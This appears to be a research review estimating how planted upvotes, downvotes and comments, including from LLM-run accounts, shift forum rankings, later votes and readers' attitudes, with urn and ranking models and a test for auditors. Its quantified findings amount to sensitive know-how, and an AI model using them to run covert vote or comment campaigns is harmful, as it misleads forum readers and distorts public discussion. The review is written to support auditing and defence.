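The second experiment ran over the same months. Another program picked the newest comment under the top post in Reddit's "rising" list, which shows posts quickly gaining attention, and then followed the same procedure as for posts. Planted upvotes did not significantly raise the average final score, but planted downvotes lowered it by 37.4% and cut the chance of reaching 2,000 points by 46.6%. The paper's text gives the loss only as a percentage. Since most comments never received a vote, the loss must come from the minority that would otherwise have done well.

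The paper gives two totals for the sample, 128,316 comments in the introduction and 96,486 in the methods. The second is the sum of the three groups (35,704 upvoted, 31,830 downvoted and 28,952 untouched). The first is larger by exactly 31,830, so it seems to include the downvoted comments twice, and 96,486 is the figure to use.

The group sizes raise a more serious doubt. With equal odds, each group should have had about 32,160 comments, give or take a few hundred. The upvoted group has 6,752 more comments than the untouched one, a difference too large to be chance, and the paper doesn't explain it. If comments dropped out of one group more often than another, for example because people deleted them, the groups may no longer be comparable. The experiment on posts has no such imbalance, so its results are more trustworthy.

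The statistical tests also give different results for upvoted comments. Comparing averages shows no significant gain, even without the top 1%. Three other tests show a clear difference from untouched comments: the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, the Mann–Whitney test, which compares the order of scores, not their size, and a comparison of the scores' logarithms. These results are compatible because, with tens of thousands of comments, a rank test can detect that many of them did very slightly better, while the average depends mainly on a few comments at the top. The largest gap between upvoted and untouched comments was between 2 and 6 percentage points, depending on the delay, compared with 8 or 9 for posts. The logarithm comparison is also flawed because it has to leave out every score of zero or below, which removes many of the comments that downvotes hurt most.

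Timing mattered more for comments than for posts. For upvotes delayed by an hour, neither the Kolmogorov–Smirnov nor the Mann–Whitney test detected an effect at the 99% level. Results for late downvotes were mixed, as the Mann–Whitney test detected no difference at delays of 10 and 30 minutes but detected one again at an hour. A general decline in the effect with delay is plausible because a comment under a rising post soon has many competitors.

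On the news site, added upvotes helped comments, and readers corrected added downvotes. On Reddit, the pattern for comments was close to the reverse. *Meta* had inferred that herding would be worse on forums that sort comments by popularity, but the Reddit result for upvotes does not support this. Several features of Reddit could explain the difference, although no experiment has tested them separately.

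Readers can correct a downvote only if they see the comment. On the news site, a downvoted comment kept its place, so the next reader could counter the downvote. On Reddit it moves down, and in a long thread it may drop out of the default view. Glenski and Weninger think this is probably why the downvoted comments did so badly. Reddit's "best" rule adds to the effect because it ranks comments much lower for early downvotes.

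Friends are also scarcer on Reddit than on the news site, where they helped offset downvotes on comments. Glenski and Weninger found that more than 99.9% of Reddit comments replied to someone the writer had never replied to before.

Readers may not have been able to see the planted upvotes. In 2013, a few months before the experiment began, Reddit started letting moderators hide the scores of new comments for a set time to reduce bandwagon voting. While a score was hidden, a planted upvote could still change a comment's rank, but readers could not be swayed by seeing the higher score. Nobody has reported how many comments in the experiment had hidden scores. An upvote also adds little to a comment that is already easy to see, such as a reply to a popular comment, and the researchers did not record each comment's position.

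### More readers, but hardly any more votes

In *Good Question!*, Wachs, Röseler and colleagues (2026) report an experiment they ran on Stack Overflow between June and October 2022, before ChatGPT's release. They gave new questions zero, one or two upvotes, adding the first within six hours of posting and the second two hours later. They aimed for 33,600 questions but lost about a third, mostly because people deleted them. That left 16,137 questions with no added upvote, 3,287 with one and 3,432 with two.

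After four weeks, planted upvotes had increased views by 12 per question (16%) and answers by 0.14 (14%), compared with averages of 75 views and 0.95 answers for untouched questions. Among questions that had no answer at the start, a planted vote raised the chance of getting one by 7.9 percentage points.

The groups were not quite alike when the researchers first measured them. Untouched questions averaged 10.6 views and 20.7% had an answer, compared with 8.9 views and 14.7% for questions with one planted vote. Wachs and colleagues attribute the difference in answers to uneven deletions, but the groups lost 32.8% and 31.5% of their questions, which is too small a difference to produce a six-point gap. Another possible explanation, based on a note in their appendix, is that they took these measurements after the upvote. Totals at four weeks are safer to use than growth since the first measurement,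 because they don't depend on the uneven starting figures.

Wachs and colleagues' results show no sign that planted upvotes attracted further upvotes. When they exclude the planted votes, the difference between questions with and without them is −0.009 points, with a 95% range from about −0.03 to +0.02. Another table in the paper shows questions with planted votes finishing 0.218 points ahead, but it is unclear what that figure measures. It can't include the planted votes, because questions with one would then be about a full point ahead and questions with two about two points. It can't count only organic votes either, if the −0.009 result is right. The −0.009 result is therefore the one to use.

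The Stack Overflow result contradicts the other experiments less than it seems to. Over four weeks, an untouched question gained a net 0.07 votes, or about one for every thousand views. At that rate, 12 extra views would bring in about 0.01 votes, too few for the experiment to detect. An 11% gain like the one for Reddit posts would also come to less than 0.01 votes. Stack Overflow had too few votes for herding or position to multiply. One reason is that users need 15 reputation points before they can upvote, and they earn points mainly when others upvote their contributions. The median asker in the experiment had exactly 15.

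The planted votes changed how many people saw a question and how many answered it, although vote counts alone would have shown no effect. They also made the people who had asked the questions more active. Within four weeks, 28.8% of those with an upvoted question asked another, compared with 27.1% of the rest, and 18.4% answered someone else's question, compared with 16.3%.

#### The second upvote

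Among these experiments, only the one by Wachs and colleagues tested a second vote on the same item. The second vote made no detectable difference to the number of answers a question received or to what the asker did next. The experiment had little chance of finding a difference, though. For askers' behavior, its power (the probability of detecting a difference of the size it observed) was only 10% to 30%. The difference would have had to be about three percentage points for the experiment to have a good chance of detecting it, which is more than the first vote's entire effect on how many people asked again.

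The second vote slightly increased views, adding about 5% to their growth when measured on a logarithmic scale, which reduces the influence of a few very popular questions. The raw averages show no gain, but they are much noisier. Wachs and colleagues do not report separately whether a second vote attracted organic votes. The evidence is therefore compatible with a second vote having no effect or a fair-sized one, and it comes from a site where extra votes are rare.

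#### An experiment on answers

Jiang (2025), in *Encouraging Online Knowledge Contributions*, also planted upvotes on Stack Overflow, between August 2023 and January 2024. The experiment covered 12,182 users, about half of whom received one upvote on an answer they had posted three days earlier. It measured what those users did next but not later votes on the upvoted answers, so it can't be used to estimate herding. Its main result is that 30.5% of the users who received an upvote posted another answer within three weeks, compared with 26.1% of the others. The upvoted users were also somewhat more likely to vote on other people's posts.

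Jiang argues that a single upvote barely affects the order of Stack Overflow's front page, because the site sorts that page by latest activity. But Wachs and colleagues describe votes as an input to the site's search and display rankings, and they found more views after an upvote. Both may be right, since readers also reach questions through search and other lists. An upvote can also have more effect on a new question than on a three-day-old answer.

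### Effects to use in a later estimate

The table gives the change in an item's final score after removing the planted vote.

| Experiment | Order of items | One upvote | One downvote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muchnik and colleagues, comments on a news site | Not by score | +25%, or about 0.5 points | No lasting change |
| Glenski and Weninger, Reddit posts | By score and age | +11%, or about 3 points; median unchanged | −5%, or about 1.5 points; median falls from 2 to 1 |
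| Glenski and Weninger, Reddit comments | By a cautious estimate of the share of upvotes | No significant change in the average | −37% |
| Wachs and colleagues, Stack Overflow questions | Votes count among other factors | About zero (−0.03 to +0.02 points) | Not tested |

A reasonable estimate is that one early upvote on a Reddit-style post raises its organic votes by 11%, within a range of 0 to 25%. The upper end comes from comments on a different site and is included for caution. The same range applies to an upvote on a comment, but the central estimate should be close to zero if the forum hides new scores or the comment is already prominent. The loss from an early downvote may range from nothing, on forums where the comment stays in place and readers can correct its score, to 37%, on forums where it disappears from view. Where few readers vote, it is better to estimate views and replies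 directly, and the Stack Overflow results suggest gains of roughly 15% in each.

Whether to use the average or the median depends on what the estimate is for. A planted upvote on a single Reddit post will most likely bring no extra votes. Someone who plants one on each of 100 posts can expect about 300 extra votes, mostly on a few posts that nobody can identify in advance. An estimate for one discussion should therefore give the chance of a large effect as well as the average effect.

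Scripts or researchers cast the votes behind these figures, and none of the accounts used an LLM. Readers could not see who had voted, so it is fairly safe to infer that a vote from an LLM-run account would affect them in the same way if the forum counts it. The age of the data is a bigger uncertainty. The Reddit votes date from 2013 and early 2014, so the percentages, like the old ranking formulas, are most relevant to lists that still show everyone the same order.

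Multiplying the effect of one vote by the number of votes would also be wrong. Four planted upvotes might raise a post's organic score by much less than the 44% that multiplication gives, if readers respond mainly to the first sign of approval, or by more, if together the votes lift the post into a list that many more people read. The single-vote experiments don't show which would happen. Which outcome occurs depends on whether an early lead keeps growing after the planted votes stop.

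## Judging whether a head start grows or fades

After the planted votes stop, a post's lead can grow in number of votes even as its share of the votes falls. Suppose a post leads its rival by 3 votes to 1, and a few days later by 210 to 190. Its lead has grown from 2 votes to 20, but its share has fallen from 75% to 52.5%. On a forum that sorts by score, the gap in votes determines which post ranks higher. The share is a better measure of how far the planted votes distorted the final count, so an auditor should track both.

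### The Pólya urn, step by step

In a Pólya urn, the chance that post A gets the next vote always equals A's share of the votes so far. The name comes from drawing a ball at random from an urn and putting it back with another of the same colour.

If both posts start with one vote, two planted votes put A ahead by 3 to 1. The next vote goes to A with probability 3/4, which raises its share to 4/5, or to B with probability 1/4, which lowers A's share to 3/5. On average, A's share after that vote is

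3/4 × 4/5 + 1/4 × 3/5 = 3/4

which is what it was before. The same is true at every later step, so the urn preserves, on average, whatever share A has when the planting stops. If each post has *n* votes and someone adds *k* to A, A's expected long-run share rises from 50% to (*n* + *k*) / (2*n* + *k*). The table shows what two planted votes do.

| Votes on each post beforehand | A's expected long-run share | Chance that A finishes ahead |
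|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 88% |
| 5 | 58% | 73% |
| 50 | 51% | 58% |

When the vote is 1 against 1, two planted votes raise A's expected share to 75%. At 50 against 50, it would take 100 planted votes to do the same. Each further vote also adds less than the one before. From 1 against 1, the first planted vote raises A's expected share to 67%, the second raises it to 75%, the third to 80% and the fourth to 83%.

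Individual runs can end far from these averages. If no votes are planted and the count starts at 1 to 1, A's final share is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100%. The early votes mostly determine that share, because the first new vote moves it by 17 percentage points, while a new vote at 50 to 50 moves it by half a point.

### How forums depart from the urn

Votes in the urn depend only on earlier votes, but real readers have their own opinions, and some arrive through a search or a direct link without seeing the ranking. If half of the voters follow the urn's rule and the other half toss a coin to choose between two equally good posts, A's expected share falls from 75% at 3 votes against 1 to about 53% by 400 votes. Its expected lead still grows from 2 votes to about 21, compared with 200 in the pure urn.

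Voters who choose at random dilute a lead without reversing it. For B to overtake reliably, some voters must prefer B and vote for it even when it is behind. *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, an article in the American Journal of Sociology, describes how this can happen when many people choose the most popular option but a substantial number choose the better one. Those who choose the better option give others a reason to choose it too, and it can climb from a small minority into the lead.

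Whether readers correct a false signal also depends on which readers it sways. Kontalexi, Gelastopoulos and Analytis (2025), in *Social Influence Distorts Ratings in Online Interfaces*, modelled sites where people see an item's average rating and then give a rating somewhere between that average and their own opinion. If critics and admirers are equally easy to sway, the average returns to its true value, and a short burst of false ratings has no permanent effect. If critics are easier to sway, the average settles above its true value, at a level that doesn't depend on the first ratings.

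Early raters can determine the outcome only if the average rating can settle at more than one level. This can happen when opinion is polarised. Kontalexi and colleagues prove that it can't happen if people give the displayed average less weight the further it is from their own opinion. Their model covers scales such as 1 to 10 stars, so it applies to upvotes and downvotes only by analogy.

The two posts in the urn model compete forever, but on Reddit or Hacker News, newer posts push both of them down the list. This limits how long a lead can grow and how long a better rival has to catch up.

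### When order matters more than count

The urn model also relies on the assumption that attention is proportional to votes. But in a ranked list, a post takes first place whether it leads by one vote or by a hundred. *Ranking-based rich-get-richer processes* (Analytis, Gelastopoulos and Stojic, 2019) works out the consequences for a fixed set of items sorted by popularity. In its model of online lists, the chance that a reader picks an item is its exposure times its appeal, as in Hogg and Lerman's model, and exposure depends only on the ranking.

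They prove that the order eventually stops changing. Whenever an item overtakes a rival that it can stay ahead of, it has at least a fixed positive chance, ε, of never losing that lead. The chance that it gains and loses the lead *m* times is therefore at most (1 − ε)^*m*, which shrinks towards zero as *m* grows.

An order can be final only if every item in it gains votes faster than the item below. Suppose post A is in first place and a better post, B, is in second. Let

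*q* = (exposure of first place × appeal of A) / (exposure of second place × appeal of B)

A can stay ahead permanently only if *q* is greater than 1, meaning that first place gives A a bigger advantage than B gets from its quality. If *q* is 1 or less, B eventually overtakes A, however many planted votes A has. When more than one order could be final, each has some chance of becoming final from any starting point, so planted votes change the odds but don't guarantee the result.

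If votes on two posts arrive one at a time and *q* is greater than 1, a standard result about random walks gives a lead of *L* votes a 1 − (1/*q*)^*L* chance of never falling to zero. Glenski and colleagues logged a fourfold gap in exposure between first and tenth place. If exposure drops by the same factor at each step, each place gets about 17% more than the next. The table uses that figure and, for comparison, a list in which first place gets twice the exposure of second.

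| Exposure of first place relative to second | B's appeal relative to A's | *q* | Lead of 1 lasts | Lead of 4 lasts | Lead of 10 lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.17 | Equal | 1.17 | 14% | 46% | 79% |
| 1.17 | 10% higher | 1.06 | 6% | 21% | 44% |
| 1.17 | 20% higher | 0.97 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 20% higher | 1.67 | 40% | 87% | 99% |

When *q* is above 1, A can also regain a lost lead, so its chance of finishing first is higher than the table shows.

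A lead that will eventually disappear may still last long enough to matter. In the third row, suppose that 10% of the readers who see A upvote it and 12% of those who see B upvote it. For every 1,000 readers who look at first place, A gains 100 votes and B gains about 103, so B needs about 1,400 readers to erase A's four-vote lead. If B's upvote rate were 50% higher than A's, 140 readers would be enough.

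The urn and the ranked list also differ in how far ahead the winner finishes. An urn can settle at any share, but in a ranked list the exposure each position gets determines the final share. Two equally good posts end up at 54% and 46% if first place gets 17% more exposure than second, and at 67% and 33% if it gets twice as much. Planted votes can therefore affect which post gets the larger share, but not how large that share is.

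Analytis and colleagues expect the same reasoning to apply to rules that combine popularity with other features. They also warn that correcting vote counts for unequal exposure may not remove the feedback if popularity itself makes an item more attractive. Their theorem assumes a fixed list and unlimited time, so on a forum where posts age, it predicts whether a lead will tend to grow or fade but not how large it will end up.

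### Music Lab

To learn how much of an item's success is luck, researchers need to run the same contest several times. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) did this with Music Lab, a website that offered 48 songs by unknown bands. Across two experiments, 14,341 people, mostly recruited through a site for teenagers, chose songs to listen to, rated them and could then download them. Some saw only the names of the bands and songs. The site assigned each of the others to one of eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier participants in that world had downloaded each song. Every song began with zero downloads in every world.

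The first experiment arranged the songs in a grid, in a new random order for each participant, so the visible counts could cause herding but not a position effect. In the second, participants who saw the counts got a single column with the most downloaded song at the top, which added the position effect.

In both experiments, downloads were more unequally spread across songs in all eight worlds than in the group that saw no counts. A song's share of downloads also varied more between worlds than between random halves of that group. Both the inequality and the variation between worlds were greater in the second experiment. The change from a grid to a column may explain some of the increase, but the rank-based model does predict an increase in both when exposure falls more steeply with rank.

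Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its share of downloads in the group that could not see download counts. The best songs rarely did badly in any world and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Songs of middling quality varied most in rank. If forum posts behave similarly, a few planted votes can change the rank of an average post more easily than the rank of a very good or very bad one.

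The outcome was hard to predict before the contest began but became easier to predict once downloads started to accumulate. In *Predictability in an unpredictable artificial cultural market*, Ormerod and Glass (2009) derived a rule for identifying the eventual winner early. They describe the rule as imperfect but of considerable practical use, and it also worked on similar data they had not used to derive it.

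The download counts in the 2006 experiments were real. In *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) created false popularity in a new experiment with 12,207 participants. They let download counts build up and then inverted them, so that the most popular song received the count of the least popular, the second most popular received the count of the second least popular, and so on. After that, they added only real downloads to the counts.

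For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the very best songs recovered in the long run, so the inversion did not persist across the whole market. This roughly matches the rank-based model, which predicts that position can hold a song above another of similar appeal but not above a much better one. Participants also downloaded fewer songs overall when the counts were false, so a manipulated ranking may reduce a forum's activity as well as misdirect it.

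A ranking can take a long time to recover from a misleading head start. Krumme, a researcher who modelled the Music Lab data, told MIT News that good songs gradually climb a popularity ranking because more of the people who sample them go on to download them, but that "it does take a long time". How long depends on the market. A forum post may drop out of sight within a day, whereas people can still discover a song much later.

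### Head starts on four platforms

Music Lab was an artificial market, but in *Field Experiments of Success-breeds-success Dynamics*, van de Rijt, Kang and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned head starts on four real sites: the crowdfunding platform Kickstarter, the review site Epinions, Wikipedia, and the petition site Change.org. Healy (2014), in *Success breeds success up to a point*, quotes their methods and many of their results, and *Nothing succeeds like success* (2014) adds the figures for Wikipedia and Change.org. All outcomes in the table exclude the head start itself.

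| Site and sample | Head start | Outcome without it | Outcome with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kickstarter, 200 new projects | A donation | 39% received later funding | 70% |
| Epinions, 305 new reviews | One "very helpful" rating | 11.4 later positive ratings | 14.9 |
| Wikipedia, 521 very active editors | An award | 31% received another award | 40% |
| Change.org, 200 petitions | 12 signatures | 52% received another signature | 66% |

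The Change.org result is the weakest. With 100 petitions in each group, a gap of 14 percentage points is barely statistically significant, and the effect on the overall rate of signing was not significant.

*Reinforcement generates systematic differences without heterogeneity* notes that in all four settings the head start multiplied the rate of later success by a factor that stayed mostly stable. This fits the urn model, in which a lead keeps its proportion. But it doesn't prove that later successes compounded, because a first donation or award that stays on display could keep attracting support at a constant higher rate even if later ones had no influence.

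Van de Rijt and Kang's team also tested larger head starts. In a second Kickstarter experiment, they gave projects nothing, a donation of 1% of the target from one donor, or 4% from four separate donors. Other donors then contributed to 32%, 74% and 87% of the projects in these groups, respectively. The difference between one donor and four was not statistically significant. On Epinions, four "very helpful" ratings did no more for a review than one.

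Votes after the first may still matter. With one donor, 74% of projects succeeded by this measure, so three more donors could have added at most 26 percentage points. Returns can also diminish while a lead compounds, as happens in the urn. In 2016, van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues repeated the petition experiment with 400 closely matched petitions and a wider range of planted signatures. This time, the more signatures they planted, the more people signed afterwards.

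On a forum, the first planted vote most likely has the largest effect, and later ones add smaller amounts. A vote that moves an item past a page break could be an exception. Head starts also matter less for items that already have support. University College London's summary of the 2014 experiments, *Success really does breed success, unique online experiments find* (2014), quotes Kang as saying that interventions have "much more effect on those coming from very little".

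### When the voters are AI agents

All of these experiments involved human audiences. *Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations* (Chupilkin, September 2026) adapted Music Lab to AI agents. Each agent was a new session of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It received the titles and abstracts of all 114 research articles that the American Economic Review published in 2025, and could choose any number to read in full. The order of the papers was randomized for each agent, so no paper benefited from its position.

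In the first of two experiments, ten communities of 100 agents made their choices one after another. Agents in five of the communities saw how many earlier agents had picked each paper, and the rest saw no counts. Those who saw counts picked 14.3 papers on average, compared with 17.3 for the others, and their choices were more concentrated. Most of an accidental early lead faded even when counts were visible. A paper that was 10 percentage points ahead among the first ten agents was later 3.1 points ahead with visible counts and 0.2 points ahead without them.

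For the second experiment, which planted head starts, Chupilkin chose 20 papers of middling appeal: 10% to 70% of agents had picked each one when they saw no counts. In each of 20 new communities, a random half of these papers started with five selections and all remaining papers started with none. Ten agents then made their choices. They picked papers with a head start 60% of the time, compared with 14.45% for the same papers in communities where those papers had no head start.

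The gap showed no sign of fading, measuring 43.4 percentage points among the first five agents and 47.7 among the last five. Ten agents are too few to show whether it would last through a hundred, and a score of five against zero is a much clearer signal than most accidental leads. The gap also overstates what a single planted item would gain, because ten papers in each community had a head start at once and probably took selections from the ten that had none.

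The agents in this experiment represent a forum's audience, not an attacker's accounts, which would vote as instructed whatever the counts were. If many honest users let AI agents vote for them, five planted votes might be enough to attract many more from those agents. Dissenters could also do less to correct the ranking, because agents that run on the same model may all react to a count in the same way, while human readers disagree with one another.

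These inferences come from an experiment in which one model chose papers from a list. Nobody has run the experiment with agents that upvote and downvote forum posts. The agents read all 114 abstracts, so the result came from herding alone. If agents fetched only the top of a ranked list, a paper's position would also affect the result.

### A practical test

An auditor needs four measurements to predict whether a head start will grow or fade, and a platform can take all of them from its logs.

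**Steepness of exposure.** The auditor counts the views at each rank and divides each count by the count at the rank below. Adjacent ranks may differ by only a few percent, but the ratio can be very large where a page ends or where Reddit stops showing comments by default. If a planted vote lifts an item above such a boundary, or a planted downvote pushes a rival below it, the change may last even if the rival is several times better.

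Votes per view measure each item's appeal when the items being compared appear in similar positions. Combining this with the exposure ratio gives *q*. Communities where most posts are about equally good are the most vulnerable to lock-in, because a small difference in position can outweigh the difference in quality.

If a displayed lead makes readers more likely to upvote an item, the increase multiplies *q*. Muchnik and colleagues found a 32% rise in upvoting among first readers. If that rise persisted on a list where first place gets 17% more exposure than second, a rival would have to be more than 54% better to be sure of overtaking the leader. The auditor should measure this effect separately for human voters and AI agents by comparing votes per view with scores shown and hidden.

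Fast turnover limits how long a lead can grow, but it also protects a lead that would otherwise fade. In the earlier example, a rival with 20% more appeal needed about 1,400 readers to erase a four-vote lead. If a typical post gets 300 readers before newer posts displace it, the leading post will usually still be ahead when that happens. If a typical post gets 14,000, the rival will probably take the lead while people are still reading.

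These measurements give a forecast, which the platform can check without casting fake votes. It can choose new posts at random, delay counting their first real upvote by, say, an hour, and compare them with posts whose first upvote counted at once. For each later period, it divides the average number of new votes per post in the group without the delay by the average in the delayed group. If this ratio rises over time, the head start is compounding. If it stays steady above 1, the head start is keeping its proportion, as in the urn. If it drops to 1, later voters have stopped responding to the head start, although the votes it already brought in still count towards the score. If it drops below 1, later voters are erasing the lead.

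## What early comments do to readers and later comments

A planted comment, unlike a planted vote, can influence readers through what it says. It can raise a topic that later commenters pick up, suggest what the community thinks, persuade a reader or provoke a reply. The effects of a single comment can move the discussion in different directions.

Comments reach fewer people than votes do, since the Reddit volunteers in Glenski and colleagues' study mostly voted without opening the thread. But comments still have a large audience. In Donati and Song's survey of US adults, 86% said they read comments on social media at least sometimes.

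### Hostile first comments and later tone

The best evidence on tone predates LLM-run accounts. In *Anyone Can Become a Troll*, Cheng, Bernstein and colleagues (2017) paid people on Mechanical Turk to discuss an article that urged women to vote for Hillary Clinton over Bernie Sanders in the 2016 primaries. Participants first took a quiz that was either easy or too hard to do well on in the time allowed, which put them in a better or worse mood. When they reached the discussion, they saw either three benign comments or three troll posts, a category that included swearing and personal attacks.

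The table gives the share of participants' own comments that were troll posts.

| Quiz | Benign first comments | Troll first comments |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 35% | 47% |
| Hard | 49% | 68% |

Three hostile comments added 12 percentage points after the easy quiz and 19 after the hard one. The levels are far too high to apply to an ordinary forum, because every participant had to write at least one comment on a bitter contest, while someone on a real forum who is put off by the tone can leave without writing anything. The experiment therefore shows how people who comment change their tone, but not how many hostile comments a thread will end up with.

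Cheng and colleagues also analysed more than 16 million posts on CNN.com. People were more likely to write a post that was later flagged for abuse if the discussion already contained flagged posts, and the strength of this link depended on the number and order of those posts. The experiment is stronger evidence, because a divisive article could produce the same pattern by angering each person separately. A quarter of the flagged posts on CNN.com came from users who had not had a post flagged before, which suggests that hostile comments can draw in people who normally behave well.

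Berry and Taylor (2017), in *Discussion quality diffuses in the digital public square*, found that when a ranking displayed better comments, the few readers who went on to comment wrote better ones. On a ranked forum, planted votes could therefore affect later comments indirectly, by changing which existing comments people read before they write. Berry and Taylor measured the effect of a comment on the person who saw it, but did not establish how far that effect spreads through a whole thread.

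The comments in these experiments did not come from LLM-run accounts. LLM-written comments would probably have a similar effect if readers believed a person wrote them, because readers would be reacting to the same kind of text. The effect could be different if readers suspected a bot.

### How many people respond

In Donati and Song's Facebook experiment, showing any comments under a post, whether supportive, opposing or mixed, raised total engagement by 13%, from 485 to about 550 people per 100,000 reached. Engagement included any action on the post, even a click to expand it.

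Three quarters of that increase came from people expanding the post, and expansions rose by almost the same amount for all three kinds of comment section. Facebook hid the comments until someone expanded the post, which would explain the similarity. Before expanding it, people could see the comment counter, which started at 20, 30 or 40 on posts with comments and at or near zero on the others. Donati and Song had hidden all but two of the comments, but the counter still included the hidden ones. Two planted comments on an empty thread would raise its counter only to 2, so the 13% probably overstates their effect.

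The comments' stance began to matter once people could read them. Opposing comments produced the 43% rise in reactions, comments and shares, while supportive ones had no detectable effect. Both kinds scored about the same on an automated measure of toxicity, so ruder language doesn't explain the difference. The effect was largest in conservative areas, where the racial justice posts started with the least engagement. In progressive areas it was small and uncertain.

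The 43% increase covers all interactions, including reactions, so it shouldn't be read as a 43% increase in replies. The counts are also very small. About 265,000 people saw each version, and the published rates imply roughly 53 interactions with the version that showed no comments and 76 with the one that showed opposing comments. In Donati and Song's earlier campaign to collect comments, reactions outnumbered comments by eight to one. If the mix was similar in the main experiment, only two or three of the 23 extra interactions were comments.

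The experiment's software also hid each new comment from other users as soon as it appeared, so that participants in one group would all see the same comments. This made the comparison cleaner, but it limits the result to the first round of responses. On a live forum, those responses could draw further responses.

#### When people write with AI tools

Møller, Romero and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media*, studied people who used AI to help them write. They put 680 US participants into groups of five on a purpose-built forum modelled on sites like Reddit. Each group held three ten-minute discussions, on cats versus dogs, the health benefits of oats and universal basic income. Groups in the control condition had no AI help. The others had one of four tools, all based on OpenAI's GPT-4o:

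- a chat assistant beside the discussion,
- ideas for starting a comment,
- feedback on a draft, or
- ready-made replies that agreed, disagreed or stayed neutral.

All four tools made comments longer. With the chat assistant, comments averaged 29 words, compared with 19 in the control groups. The conversation starters also spread participation more evenly within groups and were the only tool that clearly raised a comment's chance of getting a reply.

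Every tool led readers to leave more "dislike" reactions. Participants in the groups with the chat assistant or the conversation starters rated other people's comments as less informative and lower in quality. Participants in every tool group except the one with ready-made replies also gave lower ratings to the replies they received.

Some of this dissatisfaction may reflect suspicion that others were using AI. Participants in the control groups thought that 14% of the others were using it, compared with 38% to 44% in the groups with AI tools. Someone who has just received such a tool will wonder whether a dull reply came from one. The experiment can't separate participants' reactions to the text from their reactions to the suspicion that AI wrote it.

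Møller and colleagues also report that AI use in a thread lowers the quality of later conversation, even among people who don't use it. This is the finding closest to redirection, but the design supports it only weakly. All five members of a group had access to the same tool and chose for themselves when to use it, so the study had no randomly chosen set of non-users to compare. The effective sample is also smaller than 680, because members of a group influenced one another and each tool had only about 25 groups.

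The human participants decided what to say and mostly used their own words. In the chat condition, only 13% to 16% of comments overlapped directly with the assistant's text. An LLM-run account would generate all of its comments and pursue its operator's aim, so the results are at best a rough guide to how such comments would affect the length and perceived quality of a discussion.

#### Awards that changed little

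People don't respond to every sign of approval from an account. In the Reddit experiment by Oda and colleagues, awards did not make recipients more active. The experiment tested two types of account, each with four messages, which praised the recipient's logic, empathy or moral integrity, or said the recipient had won a lottery. The awards went to fairly inexperienced users whose post or comment had few votes and at most five replies.

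The clearest change was that people who won a bot's lottery wrote fewer and shorter contributions in the 12 hours after the award than people who received nothing. When the human-looking account gave awards praising moral integrity, recipients' later contributions drew slightly more votes, but this effect disappears under a stricter test that accounts for the number of comparisons. Oda and colleagues reported the lottery result without that correction, so it may also be due to chance.

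This is some evidence that Reddit users resist simple manipulation, but it is limited because each condition had only about 270 people, whose activity varied enormously from day to day. An earlier Reddit experiment with larger groups and anonymous awards did find benefits. Other readers could see the award badge but not the message, so the experiment tested the effect of encouraging one writer and barely tested the persuasion of an audience.

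Oda and colleagues considered adding a public comment written by GPT-4 to each award, which would have better tested the effect on onlookers. They dropped the idea because the comments were generic and repetitive, and because they feared Reddit users would react badly.

### Whether later comments take the planted side

In the Facebook experiment, showing two opposing comments raised total interactions by 0.0082 percentage points in the analysis of stance, and supportive interactions accounted for 0.0075 points of that. If people had simply copied the comments they saw, the increase would have been mostly in opposition. Donati and Song suggest that visible disagreement prompts supporters to speak up. It may also leave critics with less reason to comment, because someone has already made their point.

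Muchnik and colleagues saw a similar reaction to planted downvotes, which prompted readers who thought the low score was undeserved to respond. Planting hostile comments could therefore fill a thread with people defending the post. A community with few supporters of the post would have fewer people to defend it, but no experiment has measured how the balance of responses varies between forums.

LLM-written messages can also change which arguments people make. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) describes experiments in which small groups discussed the use of AI in healthcare for ten minutes. In some groups, a bot called ArgumentBot added arguments nobody had raised. In the larger experiment, with 2,611 participants, the bot's label varied, for example "Alex (Moderator)", "Alex (AI Moderator)" or "Alex (AI Participant)". Participants in groups with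 the bot expressed a wider range of arguments, even when the label disclosed that it was an AI.

This is good evidence that an LLM can put subjects on a discussion's agenda. But the bot was meant to fill gaps, whereas a covert campaign would normally repeat one side's arguments. A planted comment might therefore introduce a topic, but we can't infer that later commenters would adopt its position.

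Song and Yang (2026) do report changes of position in a smaller experiment, described in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*. They had 83 people talk to a chatbot that opposed their view, reinforced it or gave both sides, and then take part in an online discussion. Opinions shifted more among those whose chatbot consistently opposed them. Talking with a chatbot is much more intensive than reading a comment in passing, so the result is weak evidence about comment threads.

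### What readers come to believe

To measure beliefs, Donati and Song ran a separate survey experiment with 3,868 people. Each participant saw three posts for the same racial justice organisation. One group saw no comments, another saw two supportive comments under each post, and a third saw two opposing comments under each. Both kinds of comment kept people on the posts about 40% longer, but only the opposing comments changed their views.

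Opposing comments moved attitudes away from the organisation's position by 0.12 standard deviations. If attitudes follow a bell curve, that would move an average participant to about the 45th percentile of the group that saw no comments. The share of participants who promised to donate part of a possible lottery prize fell from 73% to about 68%. Sign-ups for the organisation's newsletter hardly changed.

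These effects didn't require much argument. Fewer than one in five comments in the collection campaign gave a reason for their position, and those selected from it for display mostly expressed a strong opinion without defending it. LLMs' main advantage over older bots is that they write well, but a few blunt sentences from ordinary users were enough to shift attitudes, so crude comments may have some of the same effect as well-written ones.

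Readers may have treated the comments as a sample of public opinion. Donati and Song asked participants to estimate how many others in the study agreed with a conservative statement about racial inequality, and paid them for accuracy. Opposing comments lowered Democrats' estimates of the share of people with progressive views. The change among Republicans was smaller and not statistically significant, and independents' estimates did not change. Yet donations fell among both Democrats and Republicans, so changed beliefs about others' views cannot explain the whole effect.

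The survey placed the comments where participants would see them, but in the Facebook feed only about 3 in 1,000 people expanded the post. To estimate the effect on a forum, an auditor should apply the change in attitudes only to readers who open the thread and reach the planted comments. The survey also measured attitudes right after participants saw the posts, so it can't show how long the change lasts.

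### The covert experiment on r/changemyview

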